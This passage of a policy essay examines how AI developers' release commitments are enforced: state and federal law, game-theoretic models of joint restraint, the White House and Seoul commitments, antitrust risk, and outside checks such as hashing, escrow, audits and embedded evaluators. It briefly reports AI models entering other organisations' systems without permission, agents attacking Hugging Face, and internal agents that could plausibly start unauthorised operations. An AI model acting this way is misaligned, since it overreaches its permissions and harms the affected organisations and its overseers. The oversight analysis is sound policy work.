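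European officials have had the power to impose fines for only four months, so nobody knows how firmly they will use it. The Commission receives the developer's safety report, while the public may see only a summary. Europeans can therefore rely on a better-informed regulator, provided that it has enough staff to read the reports and is willing to act on them.

None of these laws makes a developer publish weights. The EU encourages openness slightly by letting providers of less powerful models skip some of the documentation if they release the models under a free and open-source licence. A developer that closed such a model would lose this exemption, but the exemption is worth little compared with what the developer could earn by selling access.

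### What regulators have done so far

California had prepared to enforce its AI laws before SB 53 took effect. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). But the front page of his November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. There is no sign that the state has yet collected a penalty under SB 53.

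The older laws may be more useful than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 is still valuable because it makes companies put more of their promises and test results in writing, and those documents could become evidence in a deception case.

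### Could Congress override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so these laws remain valid unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The Senate rejected one such override in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

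Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. The federal framework for testing models before release, which the White House ordered in June, is formally voluntary. So no general federal law, other than the older rules on deception and securities, obliges a developer to keep its release commitments.

Some proposals would do more than SB 53. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a government testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. A developer couldn't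 avoid rules like these by changing its published promises.

A federal law could also leave people with less protection than they have now. If Congress overrode SB 53 and required only that developers publish a framework, a developer that ignored its own framework would no longer be breaking a law written to prevent this. It therefore matters whether a federal bill requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks as well as publish them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

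## Can developers bind themselves jointly?

Until a law binds every developer, a company that holds a model back has to worry that its competitors will release theirs. A joint promise can reduce that worry, but a company may still break it if it would gain enough by releasing alone. AI companies have made three prominent joint promises since 2023, all voluntary and without penalties.

### Two developers with unfinished safeguards

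Suppose two developers have each finished a powerful model before its safeguards are ready. Each can release its model now or wait until the safeguards are ready. The table shows one developer's payoff from each outcome, including its profits and any losses from an accident. The payoffs are the same for its rival.

| This developer's choice | If the rival holds | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
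| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Release, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 |
| Release, in the assurance game | 2.5 | 2 |

Both developers would rather hold back their models together than release them together. Holding back alone is the worst outcome for a developer, because it loses customers and its rival's risky model is on the market anyway. The two games differ only in what a developer gets by releasing while its rival holds back.

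In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that releases alone gets 4, perhaps because it could take most of its rival's customers in the meantime. Releasing is then better whatever the rival does, because the developer gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival releases. Both developers therefore release and get 2 each. A conditional promise ("we'll hold if you do") doesn't change this, because a developer that expects its rival to keep the promise can get 4 by breaking its own. It also doesn't help if one developer goes first and visibly holds, since the other still gets more by releasing.

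A penalty of 1.5 for releasing while the rival held would reduce a developer's payoff from doing so to 2.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would become the assurance game. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, if someone could collect it.

The developers might also hold each other to the promise, because they will have new models next year. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and once either breaks the promise, neither keeps it again. A developer that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If d is again the weight a developer gives to next year relative to this one, the later losses are worth d/(1−d) today, so cheating is worthwhile only if d is below 0.5. The impatient developer from the earlier examples, with d = 0.6, would keep its word, since it would lose 1.5 to gain 1.

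That changes if the developer can hide the breach for a year. It would then gain 1 this year and 1 next year, which together are worth 1.6 today, while its losses would start a year later and be worth only 0.9. Although a product launch is public, the developer can hide that the safeguards weren't ready.

In the assurance game, a developer that releases alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed model. If a developer is sure its rival will hold, it now does best by holding too, even without the threat of punishment. But a developer that expects its rival to release should still release, so two well-meaning companies can end up with 2 each because each fears the other will release.

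Developers can avoid this only if each is very confident that the other will hold. If the chance that the rival holds is p, the expected payoff is 3p from holding and 2.5p + 2(1−p) from releasing, so holding is better only if p is above 0.8. That confidence is harder to reach with several rivals if a single release would spoil the arrangement for everyone. If each of five rivals is independently 95 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 77 per cent.

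An announcement provides some assurance, but less than it seems to. A developer that secretly plans to release also wants its rival to hold, because its own payoff would then be 2.5 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same announcement as a sincere developer.

### Promises that wait for other signatures

An assurance contract is an agreement that takes effect only when enough parties have signed it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter similarly charge backers only if a project reaches its funding target, so nobody risks paying for a project that raises too little to start.

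In the assurance game, a developer can sign such a contract without committing itself to hold alone. If its rival refuses to sign, the contract never takes effect, and the developer can release and get 2 instead of holding and getting 0. If both sign, each has better reason to expect the other to hold, and a developer that expects this does best by holding too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers would sign the contract and then break it. The signing rule ensures that neither developer promises alone, but it doesn't stop one from breaking the promise while the other keeps it. The contract would also need a penalty above 1 for breaking it.

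The hard part of writing an assurance contract is deciding which developers must sign before it takes effect. If it requires too few, a developer that hasn't signed can still release a dangerous model and defeat the contract's purpose, but requiring too many may mean it never takes effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States, never have.

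For AI, the contract might require each company to delay a model's release for up to 90 days if two named laboratories found its safeguards inadequate. It could take effect once six named companies had signed and lapse 30 days after any of them withdrew. OpenAI's exception for careless competitors and Anthropic's appendix on competitors also make restraint depend on what rivals do. Under those policies, each company judges its rivals for itself, while anyone could check how many companies had signed the contract.

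### The joint promises of 2023 and 2024

None of the industry's three main joint promises works like an assurance contract. Each company took on its commitments when it signed, regardless of who else had signed.

The White House commitments of July 2023 were the broadest. The companies promised to test their models before release, but did not promise to withhold a model that did badly. They intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. The commitments led OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to announce the Frontier Model Forum within a week, which gave competitors a permanent place to discuss safety. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises, so outside researchers later had to score them from public documents.

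The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, came closer to a joint promise of restraint. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also promised to say how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing the risks.

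The Seoul signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States, so the agreement covered more of the competition than the White House commitments did. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which now publish some of the strongest open models, did not sign.

A company that signed in Seoul could also set its own thresholds, so two signatories could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. Nobody had the power to decide whether a company had broken the promise. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't commit to pausing unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't control. If that promise had bound the companies to each other, the other signatories could have objected, but Anthropic could rewrite its policy without asking any of them.

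### What six companies signed at the White House

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord isn't limited to future systems that outperform people.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

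- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
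- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The wording on hacking responds to recent failures. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

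The newspaper describes the layers as mandatory, but in Mascellino's paraphrase companies "should" adopt them, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and commit to them regardless. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" in remarks to reporters. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act if a signatory misled customers about its audits.

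The Accord is barely a release commitment. The companies promise to look for problems and fix them, but none of the four layers requires them to finish the fixes before releasing a model. The Accord includes no threshold that a model must not cross, no deadline for hiring an auditor and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. A company could comply fully and still release a model that its auditor thought was unsafe, as long as the board's committee had received the report and the company was working on the problem.

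Much of the White House accord was also easy to promise. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already followed several of its practices. The month before, for example, Meta had given its independent directors a role in approving safety criteria. The outside audit is the most useful addition, because neither of the earlier joint promises included an independent check on whether a company's controls worked.

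| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific promise | A report on each major new model | A published framework with risk thresholds, by February 2025 | An outside audit of safety controls |
| Rule against releasing a dangerous model | None | Yes, but each company sets its own threshold | None |
| Signatories | 16 companies | 20 companies | Six companies and President Trump |
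| Outside check on compliance | None | None | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Number of signatures needed before it takes effect | None | None | None |

### What has happened since the Accord

At least two signatories expected more to follow. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Trump's adviser David Sacks, who didn't sign it, treated it as complete, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

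The clearest progress since then has been at Anthropic, but it came from a promise made before the Accord existed. In an essay earlier in September, Amodei had committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Amodei had written that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He described the Accord as advocating similar steps across the industry, so it may help spread the practice.

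The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. Neither they nor the White House appear to have published any by early December. On 4 October, the government announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and including Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nothing in the announcement shows that this group will check whether companies keep their promises in the Accord.

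Anthropic's delays in November weren't a result of the Accord either, since Amodei called them voluntary and unilateral. It is too early to call the Accord a failure, because hiring auditors and setting up committees takes more than two months. But so far nobody outside the six companies can tell what each has done.

### Why agreeing to slow down might be illegal

A stronger agreement could get the companies into legal trouble. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to sell less or to sell later, because such agreements deprive customers of the benefits of competition.

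In mid-September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and other leaders said that AI development needed to slow down, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

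The subscribers will probably struggle to win. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Executives who all call for a slowdown may just be worried about the same thing. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within two months of the lawsuit.

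An actual agreement to hold models back would be much riskier, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers' society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Government approval may not help either. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise prices, the court ruled that this gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the Accord is therefore weak legal protection.

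Judges have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. The games show why that kind of agreement is hard to tell apart from a sincere safety agreement. Both developers prefer that both hold, but the payoffs measure only how well the developers themselves do. They could be better off because they avoid an accident or because neither has to spend money competing with the other.

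Courts are more lenient towards competitors that set common standards, so the Accord's audits are probably legally safe. But to escape the prisoner's dilemma, companies need to agree on limits to releases, monitor every signatory and punish any that cheat, and price-fixing cartels also depend on limits, monitoring and punishment.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. Both have a point, because OpenAI can test its models and admit outside evaluators without other developers' agreement, but a shared limit on the pace of AI, which Amodei also wants, requires the companies to agree on what the limit is.

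Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A good precedent is the 2014 announcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance could cover developers' discussions of dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

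Guidance explains when regulators are likely to sue, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. Customers who win can collect three times their losses. Congress could write an exemption that also covered private lawsuits, but it would have to be narrow enough that companies couldn't use it to discuss prices or shut out smaller competitors. An official should probably attend the companies' meetings.

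### Which game are developers playing?

Developers in both games would rather hold together than release together, so the leaders' calls for a joint slowdown don't show which game they are in. That depends on what a developer would do if it were confident that its rivals were holding. Developers have hardly ever had that confidence, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence points to a prisoner's dilemma. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, which suggests that a developer gains a lot by releasing while others hold back. ABC News lists domestic and foreign competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's wish for legal limits on everyone also fits, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma should want enforcement. But he might want the same limits if he merely doubted that other companies would hold back.

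Amodei also argued in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In terms of the games, he was claiming that the payoff for releasing alone is closer to 2.5 than to 4, at least if the limit is loose. He compared such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

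China makes it harder to turn this into an agreement, because American developers could all withhold their models and a Chinese company that had promised them nothing could still release its own. Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects testing models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still. In November he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline provides no way to punish anyone, so it would help more in an assurance game, where each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

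The companies' behaviour in the autumn of 2026 doesn't quite fit either game. Holding alone is the worst outcome in both, yet OpenAI cancelled a model in September and Anthropic delayed one in November without waiting for anyone else. For a few weeks, at least, holding alone must have been less bad for them than the table assumes. One possible reason is Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. If that is right, a careful company gains something even when its rivals do nothing.

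Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but doubts that it justifies the racing that comes with it. Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead, so it races to stay ahead, which makes the others race too. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would mislead competitors about what attracts staff, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

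Whether developers can bind themselves jointly probably depends on how much they would give up by keeping the promise. Outside evaluators are fairly cheap and don't delay a launch, and Altman agreed to them as soon as Amodei had, so for this kind of promise it may be enough for each company to be assured that the others will do the same. Withholding the best model in the world for six months looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that released its model while the others waited could take their customers. This is a guess from a few cases, and the companies themselves may not know what they would do.

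A real assurance contract would be a good test of whether developers can bind themselves without a regulator. Suppose the leading developers, with legal permission, offered to wait 60 days before releasing any model that failed an agreed safety test, with the commitment taking effect once all of them had signed. If they signed and then waited, assurance would have been enough for a delay of that length. If one of them released early while the others were still waiting, or if they refused to sign without fines for cheating, they would probably need a regulator.

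## How can outsiders check that a release commitment is kept?

Anyone can check whether a developer published a model's weights on the promised date or issued a safety report on launch day. It is much harder to find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether its safeguards met their standard, or whether its staff are already using a stronger model. Outside technical tests can answer some questions about a model, but only someone the company has given access can check whether most of these less visible promises were kept.

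| Promise | What outsiders can see | How to check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a tested model's weights by a certain date | Whether the files are there | Compare them with a fingerprint of the tested model |
| Offer the same model online as in the published files | The files and the online model's answers | Compare the two models' answers statistically |
| Publish test results at launch | The report and its date | Audit the tests behind it |
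| Release only with working safeguards | How the safeguards treat ordinary users | Let outside experts attack them before launch |
| Wait before using a new model internally | Nothing | Give evaluators access to the company's logs |

A developer can edit its web pages at any time, so a public promise is easier to check if someone has kept a dated copy. The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, stores such copies for free.

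### Fingerprints for model files

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer can publish it while keeping the model secret.

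Suppose a developer promises to publish the exact model that an outside laboratory is about to test. They could do this:

1. The developer freezes the weights, along with the settings and code needed to run them, and computes the hash.
2. The laboratory computes the hash of its own copy, checks that the two match, and publishes the result with the date.
3. When the developer releases the model, anyone can download the files and compute the hash again.
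4. If the hashes match, the public has the model that the laboratory tested. If they don't, the developer has some explaining to do.

To check that the released model is the one it tested, a laboratory needs the model file, or at least supervised access to the machine that holds it. Most outside testers get less access than that. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API and made its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. A later METR report calls the tested version "Model 3 Early", so Anthropic may have changed the model afterwards. The public can't compare hashes for a closed model, but an evaluator inside the company could compare the tested file with the one on the company's servers.

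The hashes of a hosted model and its published version can differ without bad faith. Meta gave Muse Spark extra safety training before publishing it, so the open version's hash would not have matched the hosted one's. A developer in that position could publish both hashes, describe what it changed and repeat the main tests on the final version.

### The Llama 4 that topped the ranking

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second. But it came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta disclosed in small print in its announcement, and not from the model Meta had released.

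Users soon noticed that the ranked version wrote longer, chattier answers with a lot of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta had disclosed that the Maverick model ranked on LMArena differed from the one it published, so it didn't break a promise to publish the ranked model. But a start-up that chose Maverick because of its ranking got a model that people liked much less. LMArena could have prevented this by asking Meta for the model files and running them itself, or by checking that the hosted model matched the published one before publishing a score.

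### Testing whether a hosted model matches

An outsider can test whether a hosted service is using certain published weights by running the published model separately and sending both the same questions with the same settings. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two copies of one model will often give different answers. The tester therefore has to compare how often each answer comes up.

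Suppose the tester asks both models the same yes-or-no question 200 times and gets 140 yes answers from the published model and 110 from the hosted one. If the models were identical, a gap that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. With 20 answers from each model and the same proportions (14 and 11), chance would produce such a gap about 40 per cent of the time, so the tester would have learned very little.

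*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extends the idea to longer texts. The test takes two sets of answers and measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. With about ten answers per question, the test typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the answers from 11 of them didn't match those from Meta's published weights.

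Some of those hosts may have compressed the model to save money, or added hidden instructions that changed its answers. A mismatch is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't identify the cause. A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. And the test needs published weights for comparison, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights were never released.

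### Leaving the weights with someone else

Weight escrow, which the hospital group's contract included, guards against the developer changing its mind before the release date, because an outside agent holds the weights and publishes them on that date. The agent could also publish them after another agreed event, such as the developer's bankruptcy.

The escrow agent first has to check that it has received the right model, since a developer could deposit an old version or a file that doesn't work. It can run the deposited model on a secure machine and compare its answers with those of the hosted model, using the same kind of statistical test. It then publishes the hash and encrypts the file.

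The key can be split among several organisations so that no single one holds it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. Suppose five organisations each get a different point on a parabola, and the key is the parabola's height at another point, which none of them is given. Any three can combine their points to reconstruct the parabola and find the key, but two would learn nothing about it. A thief would have to break into three organisations, and two could go out of business without blocking the release.

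Security is still a serious problem, because organisations that work with AI developers are already targets. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used up a lot of its credits, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but describes both incidents as near misses.

New evidence of danger is harder to deal with. Someone might discover after the deposit that the model can help people make a biological weapon, and if the agent still published it on schedule, nobody could undo the release. The agreement therefore needs an escape clause that depends on outside laboratories' findings, like the one in the hospital group's contract. A court or a government could also block the release, particularly if all the organisations holding the key were in one country.

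No leading developer appears to have used escrow to guarantee a release. The closest commitment is Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but Anthropic keeps those weights itself and hasn't promised to publish them. Escrow also can't enforce a promise not to release a model, because the developer still has its own copy.

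### What an auditor could check

An auditor can examine a developer's test records, interview its staff and try to break its safeguards. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes that auditors get secure access to confidential information, which they would use to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

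The institute proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level for all frontier developers now and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, so they are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate cheating.

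An audit also needs a claim that could be shown to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove". Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have evaluators investigate the open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. That seems right for broad safety claims, but a promise to test a model before launch, or to wait 14 days before using it for research, is already precise enough to audit.

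One of the two outside checks in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments, such as publishing reports on time. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it with weak safeguards. Anthropic also doesn't commit in the policy to publishing the result.

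The other check is the external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviewer receives a version with almost nothing removed and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer must say whether the public version's redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to their disagreements with Anthropic. Readers therefore learn whether the redacted evidence is important, even though they can't see it. But the reviewer may get the report up to a week after the board does, so the criticism can arrive too late to influence a decision.

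### What outside reviews have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, including when the policy didn't require it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted draft and asked Anthropic for more evidence. METR (March 2026) found that a report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly.

The next review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI systems doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk.

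The November review came closest to testing a commitment. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

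METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, outsiders would have had to rely on only the more confident public statement.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

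In autumn 2026, Anthropic began to keep Amodei's promise to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR was getting access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

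METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

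That improves on METR's usual terms for testing a model before launch. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR also warned that the test "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with thresholds in Anthropic's policies. A company that cites such a test as proof that it kept a commitment overstates what the testers claimed.

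METR's most thorough assessment of Anthropic so far ran from 12 August, two months before the company announced the embedded team, to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

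This is useful to governments, but it doesn't tell them whether Anthropic kept a release promise. The obvious next job for the embedded team is to check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait it announced in November. The evaluators would need to know when each model finished training and which models the researchers used in the following two weeks. A company's logs should contain both.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. The study showed that competing developers will let the same outsider examine unreleased models, at least for a month.

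### Evaluators who need the company's goodwill

The strongest reason to doubt these outside checks is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, but several developers give it free access and computing credits. Its greater weakness is that it can't do this work without the company's permission.

METR openly describes how voluntary participation affected its four-company pilot. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without the public finding out. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices are understandable, and METR stands by its conclusions, but its reports are probably a little more favorable to the companies than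 they would be if participation were mandatory.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, Gyges argues, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

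These are good arguments against treating METR as a regulator, but weaker arguments against giving it access. METR has already published findings that Anthropic probably didn't welcome, and an evaluator that publicly disagrees with the developer it evaluates is useful even if it has no authority over that developer.

The problem with Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is instead its financial ties to the company. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The money could solve the staffing problem. Williams and Freund had suggested in the spring that Anthropic do more to help create organisations capable of outside review, and the money should help with that too. But Accenture also earns fees by helping businesses use AI, including Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's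 own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people running the partnership may still be reluctant to lose it.

How auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment would be harder to arrange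 because so few organisations can audit them.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Even an honest evaluator may be unable to explain its findings. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information might help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and it is both a safety and a commercial reason.

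Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' committee on business and science, has challenged this reason. He asked for the full report in late November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that keeping something from competitors doesn't require keeping it from Parliament.

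Byrne has the better argument, because a committee that read the report in private could judge whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable, without publishing any of it. Politicians do leak, and Anthropic may fear that every other parliament will ask for the same access. Anthropic could reduce the risk of leaks by showing the report to a few members and a technical adviser in a secure room.

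Cotra cites METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of how open such work can be. METR explained its methods in an appendix, and Cotra tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the Anthropic assessment have to trust METR much more.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a breach before any auditor does. In 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. It had promised the White House that it would test its models, and it did test this one, so outsiders could not have learned from the published documents that staff thought the tests were rushed.

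Speaking up can cost employees money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic says in its policy that its contracts won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

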